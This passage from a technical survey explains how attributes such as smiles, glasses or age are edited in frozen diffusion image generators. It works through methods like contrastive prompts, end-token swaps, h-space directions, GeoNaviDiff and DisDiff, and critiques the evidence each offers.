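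The method is fairly robust to wording. Joining the attribute to the neutral prompt with a comma, a word such as "with", or nothing at all made little difference, and extra words for the same attribute strengthened the edit. But when an image-captioning model wrote the neutral prompt, the edit was sometimes hardly visible, perhaps because these captions tend to be long and their many details outweighed the new attribute.

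### A comparison with fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues compared their method mainly with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes a diffusion model separately for each edit. They applied four edits to 20 face photographs from CelebA, making the faces tanned, male, a sketch or a Pixar character. They also edited 20 pictures of churches from LSUN, a dataset of scenes, making the churches golden, wooden, snowy or red brick. Eleven workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, saw each original with both methods' edits in random order. They chose which edit showed the attribute better while looking natural, which preserved the rest of the image better, and which was better overall.

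The frozen model beat DiffusionCLIP on six of the eight attributes, in nearly all three respects, but lost on "sketch" and "Pixar". When DiffusionCLIP failed, it typically overdid the edit. For example, when it made a church golden, it also turned the sky and ground gold.

The result shows that a frozen model with 50 trained weights can compete with a method that retrains the network for every edit. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning itself, because the two methods also started from different models. DiffusionCLIP's face model was trained specifically on human faces, which Wu and colleagues suggest is why their method lost two of the comparisons. The study is also small, with 20 source images per edit and 11 raters. The comparisons with other editing methods, such as Imagic and Prompt-to-Prompt, are only side-by-side pictures, in which Imagic preserved slightly more of the original.

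### Subtracting what the prompts have in common

A new word in the prompt can change the picture in unwanted ways because the whole prompt pulls on the image, including the parts that are supposed to stay the same. Wu and De la Torre (2024), in *Contrastive Prompts Improve Disentanglement in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, remove the common part by subtraction. They work with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and use two prompts that differ in only a few words, such as c⁺ = "a portrait photo of a cat with eyeglasses" and c⁻ = "a portrait photo of a cat". The guided noise prediction is

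ε̃ = ε₀(x_t, t) + λ · [ε(x_t, t, c⁺) − ε(x_t, t, c⁻)]

where ε₀ is the prediction of the model they want to steer. Ordinary classifier-free guidance subtracts the prediction for the empty prompt, so its bracket contains everything that the prompt contributes, cat included. Here the two predictions should agree on the cat, and mainly the eyeglasses should remain.

The formula is derived from Bayes' rule. For a classifier that decides whether a noisy image came from c⁺ or c⁻, the gradient of the log-probability of c⁺ is the difference between the two gradient fields, multiplied by a factor that includes the probability of c⁻. In the exact version, the push therefore fades as the eyeglasses become clear. Computing this factor at every step takes a lot of computation, so the method replaces it with a constant, and the push continues even after the attribute has appeared.

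Side effects can be measured by generating each image with and without guidance from the same random numbers and averaging the distance between corresponding pixels. Contrastive prompts gave a smaller distance than classifier-free guidance on cats (0.271 against 0.341), dogs (0.265 against 0.287) and human faces (0.104 against 0.118). A weaker edit would also reduce the distance, but it is an unlikely explanation for cats and dogs, because their images matched their prompts better under contrastive guidance (for cats, CLIP scores of 0.333 against 0.311). For human faces the CLIP scores were almost equal.

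These figures come from a system that was only partly frozen. The frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5 supplied the bracketed difference, but the model it steered was a copy the researchers had fine-tuned on cats, dogs or faces. They also used the original model to steer itself. Varying λ from −8 to 8 gradually changed how cute a fox looked or how sunny a scene was, but they show these results only as pictures.

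They also added contrastive prompts to two methods for editing real images, SDEdit and their own CycleDiffusion, and tested them on 150 editing tasks. The edited images stayed closer to the originals, and the change in the image better matched the change in the text. The plain CLIP score, which compares the edited image with the target prompt, fell slightly for both methods (from 0.344 to 0.336 for SDEdit). They ran 15 random trials per setting for each task and kept the best one, so a single attempt would probably give worse results.

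### Is the separation in CLIP or in the image network?

Stable Diffusion combines a text encoder, CLIP, with an image network that a different team trained for a different purpose. If CLIP's text embedding already represents "smile" separately from other attributes, the image network may have learned only how to draw it.

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, argue for this view. They used an existing dataset in which people had rated 1,000 nouns from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as "is it dangerous?" and "does it have corners?". They gave Stable Diffusion each noun as a one-word prompt, generated 50 images per noun, and recorded the activations in CLIP's text encoder, at the U-Net's bottleneck and at its output. Then they trained linear probes (ridge regressions) to predict the ratings from the activations,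 and tested them on unseen nouns.

Nearly all the probes did better than chance, including 99.74% of those that read the final compressed image. The error was lowest at the last layer of CLIP, higher at the bottleneck, and higher still at the U-Net's output.

The researchers then tested whether the probes kept attributes apart. They counted two attributes as entangled if the weights of their probes were more similar or more opposed than chance would produce. They applied the same test to the human ratings and compared the results for each pair of attributes.

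| Where the probes read | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only in the human ratings | Same result in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

In the probes, attributes that people treat as separate were entangled about five times as often at the U-Net's output as in CLIP. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and the diffusion process acts as a visual decoder.

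The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the ratings describe exactly the noun that CLIP receives, whereas each generated picture adds a random pose and background. Image features would therefore predict the ratings less well even if the image network separated the attributes perfectly.

The entanglement test is also more sensitive for probes with more inputs. The cosine similarity between two unrelated lists of d weights typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.09 for the CLIP probes (about 120 inputs) and about 0.02 for the probes of the U-Net's output (1,550 to 1,950 inputs). A similarity of 0.1 would therefore count as chance in CLIP but as entanglement at the output. The bottleneck probes fall in between, with 600 to 1,100 inputs, so this effect alone could produce the order in the table.

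Finally, a probe shows that information is present, but not that changing it would change the picture. None of these experiments edited an image.

A different measure gives nearly the opposite result. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make a model forget a concept, estimates what share of a concept's activations lie close to those of related concepts. It compares ten concepts, including horse, pony, dog, car and castle, in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the 1.x models. In the CLIP embeddings, all except castle overlapped completely with a neighbour. In the image network, only horse (0.72), car (0.68) and dog (0.60) overlapped at all.

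Both results can be true because the two studies measure different things. Horses and ponies can lie close together in CLIP's space while size and colour still vary along separate directions. Wang and colleagues call their comparison descriptive because they averaged the activations differently in the two parts of the model.

The choice of text encoder also seems to matter. With the same method, they found no overlap for any of five concepts in T5, a language model used as a text encoder in the newer image generator FLUX.1-schnell. *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (2026) tests whether an embedding preserves the separate parts of a prompt. T5 and CLIP both did worse on that test than two encoders trained to predict the next word, so an encoder can evidently do well on one kind of separation and poorly on another.

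### Editing with one token

Experiments that change part of the text embedding and look at the resulting picture give more direct evidence. CLIP's encoder adds an end token after the last word of the prompt and fills the remaining positions with copies of it. Each position takes in information from everything before it, so the end token can summarise the whole prompt, and CLIP is trained to match this token's vector to the picture. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that images generated from the end token alone matched their prompts almost as well as normal images, with CLIP scores of 0.31 against 0.33 in Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.30 against 0.34 in SDXL. *STEDiff* (2026) likewise reports that a single end token is enough to produce a similar image.

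Yi and colleagues swapped the end tokens within 3,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images mostly followed the prompt that supplied the end tokens. When they combined the words "a brown chair" with the end tokens of "a blue bird", the model drew a bird, but some of the brown remained. They suggest that a colour can remain because it doesn't conflict with the shape the end tokens have already determined.

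In *The Curious Case of End Token*, Yesiltepe, Dalva and Yanardag (2024) edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 images by swapping the prompt's end token. They take the embedding of a source prompt, such as "a headshot of a woman", replace its end token with the one from a prompt that contains the attribute, such as "a person with eyeglasses", and scale the new vector by a factor w. With the same starting noise and no training, the model then generates the woman wearing glasses. The swap applies from the beginning of generation, so it doesn't need the late timing that Wu and colleagues relied on.

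One likely reason the woman remains, whereas the bird replaced the chair, is the number of end tokens. Yi and colleagues found that end tokens are influential partly because they outnumber the words, while the formula of Yesiltepe and colleagues inserts one end-token vector with an adjustable weight. The two prompts in a portrait edit are also much more alike than prompts for a bird and a chair.

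Twenty-five people rated the edits from 1 to 5. The end-token method scored 3.20 for edit quality and 3.12 for disentanglement. It scored higher than the editing methods SEGA (2.76 and 2.64) and CycleDiffusion (2.99 for both) but lower than LEDITS++ (3.58 and 3.27). The disentanglement score is hard to interpret because the question printed for it covers only whether the attribute is visible in the edited image. The edit quality question covers both whether the image shows the attribute and whether it still shows the same person.

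When the method gave a bearded man blue eyes, it also removed his beard. Yesiltepe and colleagues attribute this to biases in CLIP, and they saw the same problem with competing methods. This example alone isn't enough to tell whether the text encoder or the image network connects the two attributes.

### Directions for single words

*Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) comes closer to telling the two apart. It uses a frozen SDXL and changes only the vector for the subject of the prompt. The method subtracts the vector for "person" in "a young person" from the vector for "person" in "an old person" and averages the difference over many such pairs. Adding a multiple of this average to the vector for "person" in another prompt makes the person older or younger by degrees. Because the change affects only one word, a user can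 age the woman in a picture without changing the man next to her.

This direction comes entirely from CLIP, and it can change more than the intended attribute. A direction for the price of a vehicle, for example, also turned the car to face the other way. The researchers then trained a direction vector using the frozen image network. They generated an image, computed the network's predictions for "old" and "young" versions of the prompt, and adjusted the vector until adding it had the same effect as the difference between the predictions. The trained vectors changed the attribute just as much but altered the rest of the image less, and the car mostly kept its orientation. Some of the unwanted changes therefore came from finding the direction by subtracting CLIP embeddings, since the embedding space contained a better one.

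The vectors also worked, without further training, in other image generators that use one of SDXL's two CLIP encoders, including some that are not diffusion models. They therefore can't depend on the details of one image network. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found usable directions without contrasting prompts by splitting a single prompt's embedding into its singular vectors, the main independent directions in which it varies. For "a photo of car", one of these directions ranged from outdated to sporty. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares training-free steering through the text embedding with learned controls, and *SliderEdit++* (2026) lists both among the current methods for adjusting the strength of an edit.

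Even the trained vectors had side effects. When the researchers changed only the vector for "woman" in a prompt about a woman on a sofa in her flat, the sofa and the plants on the shelves changed along with her age. The vectors for the other words stayed the same, so the image network must have linked the woman's age to her furniture, presumably because the two go together in its training pictures. Leaving the trained vector out for the first few steps greatly reduced these changes without extra computation.

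## Do the network's internal features hold reusable semantic directions?

Since the image network can entangle attributes, researchers have looked for separate controls inside it, mostly in h-space, the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck. The best-known experiments use small unconditional models, each trained on only one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches. These models have no text encoder, so any structure in their features comes from the pictures and the noise-prediction loss.

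### Why the shift goes into only half of the sampling step

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, introduced h-space for editing real photographs with a frozen model. The simplest method is to invert a photograph to its starting noise, then add a shift Δε to the noise prediction at each denoising step. When they tried this with random shifts, the picture came out almost identical to the original.

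The reason is that the noise prediction enters each DDIM step twice, with opposite signs. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise to get the clean-image estimate x̂_0, and then adds it back at a lower noise level s to get x_s. Adding Δε to the prediction therefore changes x_s by

[√(1 − ᾱ_s) − √ᾱ_s · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t] · Δε

With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, a step from t = 500 to t = 499 gives 0.9595 − 0.9648 = −0.0053, so only about half a percent of the shift remains.

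Kwon and colleagues' method, Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process), applies the shift when it computes x̂_0 but adds back the unshifted noise prediction. In the example, the shift then enters x_s with a factor of −0.9648 instead of −0.0053. The sampler has to run the network twice at every step because it needs both the shifted and unshifted predictions.

The asymmetry strengthens the control but may be less essential than this suggests. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) applied their shifts in both places and still changed attributes. With a larger shift, this version gave edits very similar to those of the asymmetric one. This is probably because the shift does not cancel completely. When a 50-step sampler goes from t = 500 to t = 480, the bracket is 0.95 − 1.06 = −0.11, so about a tenth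 of the shift remains. These remainders add up over many steps if the shift always points the same way, whereas fresh random shifts largely average out.

### Moving the shift to the bottleneck

Kwon and colleagues' asymmetric reverse process did not by itself give them a reusable edit. When they optimised a shift of the noise prediction to make one face smile, the same shift distorted other faces. They then moved the shift to the U-Net's bottleneck, which in their 256×256 models holds 512 channels on an 8×8 grid, or 32,768 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the image. Besides its smaller size, the bottleneck has the advantage that no skip connection feeds directly into it. These connections copy feature maps from the U-Net's shrinking half to its expanding half.

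To check their choice of layer, the researchers trained the same kind of shift at other depths. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the image. Shifts in the layers on either side of the bottleneck produced the desired edits, but their training settings were hard to tune. Shifts in most layers closer to the output caused severe artifacts.

Training adjusts the shift Δh_t to minimise a loss with two parts. One is the directional CLIP loss that Wu and colleagues also used, applied here to the original and edited clean-image estimates and to prompts such as "face" and "smiling face". The other penalises pixel differences between the two estimates. Optimising a separate shift for every timestep needed many iterations and a carefully chosen learning rate, so Kwon and colleagues trained a small network with two convolution layers that takes h_t and t and outputs Δh_t. Each attribute needs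 its own network, which trains on 1,000 images in about 20 minutes on three graphics cards while the diffusion model stays frozen.

The edit covers only the early part of generation. Kwon and colleagues stop it once the clean-image estimate is close to the original picture (an LPIPS distance of 0.33), and continue for longer when the two prompts differ more. Counting down from 1000 timesteps, the edit stops at t = 513 for a smile, 446 for a Pixar character, and 321 for a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo. This matches the earlier evidence that the model settles the layout first, and that changes of style need a longer edit than changes of expression.

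### The properties claimed for h-space

Kwon and colleagues report that the same shift has the same effect on different pictures. When they optimised a smile shift on one face and applied it unchanged to others, those faces also smiled. They also averaged the shifts that their small network produced for 20 random faces, and the average gave almost the same edits as each face's own shift. These results are direct evidence for transfer, one of the two tests of disentanglement.

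"Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space" also claims that shifts in the network's internal features can be scaled and added together. Doubling a shift strengthened the attribute. Multiplying the smile shift by a negative number gave the opposite expression, although it had been trained only to produce smiles. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced a face with all three attributes.

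A further claim is that h-space tolerates disturbance. Random vectors added there, as long as the smile shift, left the face realistic and only slightly different, and random vectors three times as long produced varied but still realistic changes. Random shifts of the noise prediction, with the asymmetric step, severely distorted the picture. The random changes in h-space had no particular meaning, so a realistic result doesn't mean that a vector has a clear one.

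The claim that feature shifts are stable across timesteps holds only approximately. Replacing the separate shifts with their average over the editing period gave similar pictures, with occasional small differences in details such as hair. The average matched less well for changes far from the training data, such as turning a photograph into a Modigliani portrait. Each timestep's shift also differed more from the average as generation went on.

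*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) studies a model that, like Stable Diffusion, works on compressed pictures. The model's h-space activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels examined. These clusters show that the activations carry information about style, but not that a fixed shift would move a picture from one style to another. Kwon and colleagues found that Asyrp seldom changed overall style or objects at the edge of the picture.

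Nearly all the evidence for these properties is example pictures. The numerical evidence comes from a comparison of Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a fine-tuning method. Eighty people judged 40 sets of pictures, and they preferred Asyrp overall in 95% of judgements for smiling and sad faces, 63% for changes outside the training data (Pixar and Neanderthal), and 77% for churches. The questions covered image quality, whether the attribute looked natural, and overall preference, so none directly tested isolation.

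DiffusionCLIP did better, however, on segmentation consistency, an automatic measure that compares the outlines of regions such as hair and mouth before and after an edit. It scored higher than Kwon and colleagues' method on all five face edits (91% against 89% for smiles, and 90% against 77% for Pixar). Kwon and colleagues argue that a real smile has to move the mouth and that DiffusionCLIP mostly changes texture and colour. That is a reasonable explanation for smiles, but it doesn't explain the result for "tanned" (93% against 86%), an edit that shouldn't move any outlines.

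The evidence is also weaker for more varied data. In a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Kwon and colleagues found that h-space was not divided by class. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange all had different activations. They had to collect similar pictures before they could train a shift.

### Finding directions without prompts

Asyrp shows that a useful shift exists in h-space, but it relies on CLIP to find that shift. Haas and colleagues studied the stricter question of whether semantic directions stand out without such guidance, using a frozen model trained on celebrity faces.

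One experiment tested how much of a picture is determined by h-space, the space of the network's bottleneck activations. Two faces were generated, then generated again with their bottleneck activations swapped at every timestep and everything else kept fixed. High-level content, such as gender, swapped between the images, while the backgrounds stayed where they were. The rest of the picture depends on the starting noise, the randomness added during sampling and the skip connections, so h-space is not a complete code for an image.

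To find editing directions, they generated many random faces, recorded the activations h_t at every timestep, and computed the principal components of these activations. Each editing direction combines the components of the same rank from all timesteps. Several of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length barely altered the face, and longer ones ruined it.

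Principal components of raw pixels need not match attributes such as pose, age and gender, so the match at the bottleneck must come from what the network computes on the way there. The data may also contribute a lot. In aligned portraits, the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place, and these attributes account for much of what varies. In models trained on churches and bedrooms, the principal components changed the pictures in ways that were harder to name. Even for faces, nearly all the components caused global changes, and the only local change Haas and colleagues saw was to the smile.

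In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) also computed principal components in h-space, but got worse results. (This is a different team from the Park and colleagues of *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*.) Their components changed expression, rotation and age somewhat, but with severe distortion or several attributes changing at once. They and the team with better results offer only pictures as evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models, how each team applied the directions, or the choice of examples. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) also searches for directions without labels, and keeps Asyrp's asymmetric step.

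### Untangling mixed directions

Someone has to look at the results to find out what an unsupervised direction does. To get directions with known meanings, Haas and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise 40 facial attributes. For each attribute, they calculated the difference between the average activations of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring generated faces. In h-space, a few labelled faces were enough to find a stable smile direction. The same calculation on the starting noise x_T needed more than 200, which suggests that h-space is better organised.

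These directions were badly mixed. Adding eyeglasses also made people older, presumably because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often. Haas and colleagues corrected this with a projection. If v₁ is the direction for glasses and v₂ is the direction for age, they subtract from v₁ the part that points along v₂:

v = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

The result is perpendicular to the age direction. The same calculation extends to several unwanted attributes at once.

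In one test, researchers edited 100 random faces for each of five attributes, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to measure how much every attribute changed.

| Edit | Change in the intended attribute, before and after projection | Largest side effect before projection | Largest side effect after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26, then 0.24 | Gender, 0.31 | Glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32, then 0.38 | Age, 0.68 | Hat, 0.36 |
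| Age | 0.74, then 0.59 | Gender, 0.66 | Glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66, then 0.39 | Age, 0.58 | Smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41, then 0.44 | Gender, 0.66 | Smile, 0.13 |

Before the projection, the smile, glasses and hat edits each changed some other attribute more than the intended one. Afterwards, the intended attribute changed most in all five rows. The side effects remained large, though, and one grew. The original glasses direction changed the hat score by 0.14, while the corrected one changed it by 0.36, nearly as much as it changed the glasses score. Evidently, perpendicular directions in h-space do not guarantee independent changes in the picture, because the rest of the network is not linear.

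The scores are imperfect because CLIP may itself associate hats with glasses. The method trains nothing new, but it relies on a classifier to name the attributes and on researchers to choose which ones to hold constant. The attributes are not already separate in the frozen model's space, although subtraction removes much of the mixing.

### Following what the network is sensitive to

Averages over many faces tend to miss local changes such as closing the eyes. Haas and colleagues found such changes by studying one image at a time. At each timestep, they looked for the changes to h_t that most alter the predicted noise, and therefore the clean-image estimate. For small changes, these are perpendicular directions given by the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to h_t.

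These vectors opened and closed the eyes or mouth, or raised the eyebrows, and had similar effects when the researchers applied them to other faces at the same strength. A user can also restrict the search to a region by multiplying the predicted noise by a mask, so that only changes inside the mask count. The mask isolates changes by location, but a person supplies it for each picture, and a change confined to the mouth could still mix a smile with lipstick.

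In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) asked which changes to the noisy image x_t alter the bottleneck, whereas Haas and colleagues asked which changes to the bottleneck alter the output. Park and colleagues therefore control the image through a direction in x_t and measure the effect in h-space. They measure it there because distances in h-space appear to track differences in meaning, while the pixel-by-pixel distance between two noisy images is a poor measure of how much their meaning differs.

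If J is the Jacobian of h with respect to x_t, a small step v in the noisy image changes h by about J·v. The squared length of that change is

‖J·v‖² = vᵀ Jᵀ J v

This way of measuring v is called a pullback metric because it carries distances in the feature space back to the space of noisy images. Suppose a toy network has two inputs and two outputs, and one unit along the first input changes h by 3 while one unit along the second changes it by 0.5. The first input is then the leading direction, even though both steps are the same length in the noisy image.

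The full procedure edits a photograph at a single timestep:

1. Invert the photograph to x_T with DDIM in 100 steps, then denoise it as far as the chosen timestep t.
2. Find the unit vector v₁ that changes h the most, then the vector v₂ that does so among those perpendicular to v₁, and so on, up to 50 vectors.
3. Choose one of them by looking at its effect, since none has a label.
4. Replace x_t by x_t + γ · [ε(x_t + v, t) − ε(x_t, t)], where γ sets the strength.
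5. Finish the generation as usual.

The vectors in step 2 are the right singular vectors of J. For a face model with the dimensions given above, J would have more than six billion entries, so the algorithm never computes the full matrix. It starts with random vectors, repeatedly multiplies them by J and then by its transpose, and keeps them perpendicular to each other. They converge to the directions that J amplifies most. Finding 50 vectors takes three to four minutes on one graphics card, and finding three takes ten seconds.

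Step 4 resembles classifier-free guidance with a perturbed image in place of a prompt. Adding v directly to x_t sometimes gave noisy pictures, whereas passing the perturbed image through the network first gave similar edits of better quality. Park and colleagues say they don't know why.

The procedure requires no training or labels. Random vectors, used as a control, degraded the picture, but projecting them onto the 50 directions first produced meaningful edits, such as a change of pose.

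### Carrying a direction to another image

A direction found for one photograph need not mean the same for another, because each photograph has its own J. Park and colleagues transfer directions through h-space. Let u be the change in h that corresponds to the chosen direction for photograph A, and let u′₁ to u′₅₀ be the leading directions in h-space for photograph B. The transfer keeps the part of u that photograph B's directions can express:

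u′ = ⟨u, u′₁⟩ · u′₁ + … + ⟨u, u′₅₀⟩ · u′₅₀

It then finds the change to B's noisy image that produces u′. The researchers call this parallel transport, the mathematical term for moving a vector along a surface while turning it as little as possible. The single projection only approximates parallel transport, and the approximation relies on h-space being nearly flat.

The space of noisy images is curved. In the earlier preprint, Park and colleagues measured how much the leading directions turn along different paths between pairs of images. The total was 10.3 along a straight line, 7.7 along an arc of a sphere and 6.0 along a path that followed the local geometry. A fixed vector in x_t therefore gradually loses its meaning as it moves away from the image it was found on.

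### What changes with timestep, data and prompt

The directions Park and colleagues found change from coarse to fine as generation proceeds. Edits at the start (t = T) changed attributes such as age or species, while edits at 0.6T changed facial expression or the colour of a nose. The vectors also moved from broad, blurry patterns to fine ones.

Directions also become harder to transfer between images over the same period. Park and colleagues measured the angles between two images' sets of leading directions in h-space and found that the sets were most alike at t = T and moved apart as the noise decreased. Accordingly, directions carried from one image to another worked well at T and poorly at 0.6T. Park and colleagues report that only a few directions dominate at T, while later timesteps have many of similar strength, so different images have less in common. They built directions for general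 use by averaging the closest matches across images, and did so only at T.

This qualifies Kwon and colleagues' claim that the same shift works across images and timesteps. They edit during roughly the first half of generation, when images are still most alike, and they too saw the agreement weaken later. The reusable directions therefore seem to be mostly those for coarse attributes, with fine attributes depending more on the particular image.

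The training data also matter. The leading directions stayed similar from one timestep to another in models trained on aligned faces or flowers, but not in a model trained on ImageNet. This agrees with Kwon and colleagues' trouble with oranges and with Haas and colleagues' weaker results on churches and bedrooms. Much of what looked like a general property of h-space may hold only for small models trained on uniform data.

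Park and colleagues tested the effect of prompts using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 50 captions from a standard image collection. Prompts with high CLIP similarity gave similar leading directions, especially early in generation. After about 0.7T, the prompt made less and less difference. This is consistent with the prompt-switching results, where the prompt had most of its effect early.

The prompt can also completely determine what the directions change. When Park and colleagues computed them with the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made the animal in the picture more like a lion. With "zebra", the top five produced nearly identical results. These directions therefore give a user strong control over the prompt's subject, but no separate control over the subject's attributes.

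### Where the directions fail

Some directions change several attributes at once, even in the small models. A direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, and one that added long hair also turned a man into a woman. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, which contain few women with beards and few men with long hair. They suggest that splitting the Jacobian into perpendicular directions naturally gives some disentanglement, but they don't measure how much. Perpendicularity only makes the directions different from one another. It doesn't ensure that beard and gender get separate directions.

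The problems are more serious in Stable Diffusion. The preprint reports fewer usable directions than in the small models, and some of these changed the picture abruptly as the researchers increased their strength. General directions worked only within one prompt. For instance, one direction zoomed out on different pictures made from the same prompt, but another prompt would need its own set of directions. Park and colleagues suggest that the compressed space in which Stable Diffusion works may have a more complicated shape than ordinary image space, or that the text conditioning complicates it.

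In the smaller models, directions transfer between images best at t = T. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, edits at T caused drastic, unexpected changes, except in landscapes without a main object, so the researchers edited at 0.7T and 0.6T instead. If directions in Stable Diffusion also transfer best at T, they are easiest to reuse across images at the timestep where edits are least stable.

Directions computed with a prompt about a pose or an action sometimes changed the subject's identity, and the background often changed too. Turning a giraffe into a tiger worked badly because the method strengthens or weakens signals already present in x_t, so it cannot move far from the original shape. Park and colleagues suspect that x_t does not separate identity well and point out that edits in h-space had preserved it better.

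### Borrowing controls from StyleGAN

Asyrp trains a new network for each attribute, which would be unnecessary if h-space contained ready-made controls. In *GeoNaviDiff* (October 2026), Sun, Guo and colleagues start from the view that h-space encodes high-level content but does not represent it as explicit coordinates that a user could pick and reuse. Their method takes its controls from StyleGAN2 instead.

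StyleGAN2 has thousands of internal channels, and individual channels often control a single local feature. An existing unsupervised method groups channels with similar effects, and a vision-language model (or a person) discards the groups without a clear meaning. StyleGAN reproduces real photographs poorly, so GeoNaviDiff uses it only to demonstrate the edit and generates the image with the diffusion model.

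For each training photograph, the method uses StyleGAN to make a copy and a second copy with one channel changed. It adds the same noise to all three pictures and records their activations in the U-Net. The difference between the two copies' activations captures the edit without StyleGAN's reconstruction errors, which both copies share. The method transfers this difference to the real photograph's activations. A network called the Navigator learns to predict the result from the channel change, the timestep and the photograph's own activations. The U-Net, StyleGAN and the encoder that maps photographs into StyleGAN stay frozen, and one Navigator handles all of a dataset's attributes.

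Sun and colleagues also object to the way Asyrp adds its shift. The squared length of the shifted activation is

‖h + Δh‖² = ‖h‖² + 2⟨h, Δh⟩ + ‖Δh‖²

Adding a shift perpendicular to the bottleneck activation h still makes the activation longer. If the shift is half as long as h, the squared length becomes 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 times its old value, so the length grows by 11.8%. According to Sun and colleagues, citing *Training Free Content Injection Using H Space in Diffusion Models* (2024), the length of the bottleneck activation normally correlates with the length of the features in the skip connections, and disturbing that relation causes visible artifacts.

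GeoNaviDiff rotates h instead of adding to it. It scales h to length 1, moves it along the unit sphere by the predicted angle, and restores its original length. In the example, a rotation of about 27 degrees gives the same final direction as the addition, without the 11.8% increase in length. At each step, the Navigator receives activations from an unedited copy of the generation, so that errors from earlier edits do not affect later ones.

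The table compares the results with Asyrp's and with the best earlier score on DCI, the disentanglement measure that penalises variables for tracking several factors. FID measures how much the generated images, as a group, differ from real ones, and OFlow measures how much an edit changes parts of the image that should stay the same. Lower scores are better for both.

| Dataset | FID, Asyrp and GeoNaviDiff | OFlow, Asyrp and GeoNaviDiff | DCI, best other method and GeoNaviDiff |
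|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces (FFHQ) | 53.9 and 26.8 | 0.18 and 0.08 | 0.61 and 0.76 |
| Animal faces (AFHQ-v2) | 20.9 and 13.7 | 0.15 and 0.07 | 0.57 and 0.73 |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 28.5 and 18.9 | 0.19 and 0.06 | 0.62 and 0.69 |

GeoNaviDiff also scored best on every measure among the eleven methods compared. Asyrp has no DCI score because it has no fixed list of variables to examine. GeoNaviDiff's list comes from StyleGAN, so its high DCI probably reflects StyleGAN's channels more than h-space. Its low OFlow is more relevant because OFlow measures what changed in the pictures. A frozen diffusion model can evidently make many fairly isolated changes through its bottleneck when something else specifies them.

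The premise that h-space has no built-in list of semantic directions is harder to judge, because the main comparison leaves out the two most obvious candidates, Haas and colleagues' principal components and Park and colleagues' directions. Their mixed results on faces and poorer results elsewhere support the premise, but a direct comparison on the same measures would be better evidence.

### Sparse features

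Researchers also look for controls inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on activations from the frozen model. It rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any one picture, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Researchers hope each number will stand for one recognisable thing, because a picture contains only a few of all the things that could be in it. This is the kind of built-in assumption that, by Locatello's theorem, any method that works without labels needs. It suits objects and accessories, which are present or absent, better than age or pose, which every face has to some degree.

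*CASL* (concept-aligned sparse latents, 2026) applies sparse features to diffusion models and uses Asyrp as a baseline for editing. Aligning features with concepts makes them easier to use, but someone has to choose the concepts, as with Haas and colleagues' classifier. The comparison may understate what a learned shift can do, because the Asyrp baseline was trained on 100 images of celebrity faces, while Kwon and colleagues used 1,000.

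An internal feature can be selective in what activates it without being selective in what it changes. A feature that responds only to pictures with glasses may still change the person's age when a user increases it, as the original glasses direction did in Haas and colleagues' test. Detecting this side effect requires editing the feature and measuring what else changes in the picture.

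## How does DisDiff split a pre-trained model's gradient field into factors?

Studies of h-space look for controls in a network's activations, while DisDiff (Yang et al., 2023) looks for them in the network's output, the noise prediction, which is proportional to the gradient field. DisDiff starts from a frozen model that generates pictures without prompts or labels. It aims to discover the factors that vary in the training pictures, also without labels, and to learn a separate gradient field for each one. Adding the field for "red floor" to the model's own field should then produce pictures that all have red floors but vary freely in everything else.

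DisDiff's main experiments use small unconditional models with no text encoder, which generate 64×64 pictures of one kind, such as simple 3D scenes or faces. The user controls the output with an example picture instead of a text prompt. For example, DisDiff extracts the floor colour from one picture and applies it to another.

### From one field to several

By Bayes' rule, the field for pictures with a factor f is the frozen model's own field plus ∇ log p(f | x_t), so DisDiff has to learn only the second term. Since there are no labels for f, DisDiff replaces the factors with N vectors, z^1 to z^N, of 32 numbers each. A small convolutional encoder computes them from the clean picture, and a decoder G estimates one field per vector. The decoder is a single network that runs once per factor, with an extra input that identifies the factor. The noise prediction with all the factors included is

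ε(x_t, t) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · [G(x_t, z^1, t) + … + G(x_t, z^N, t)]

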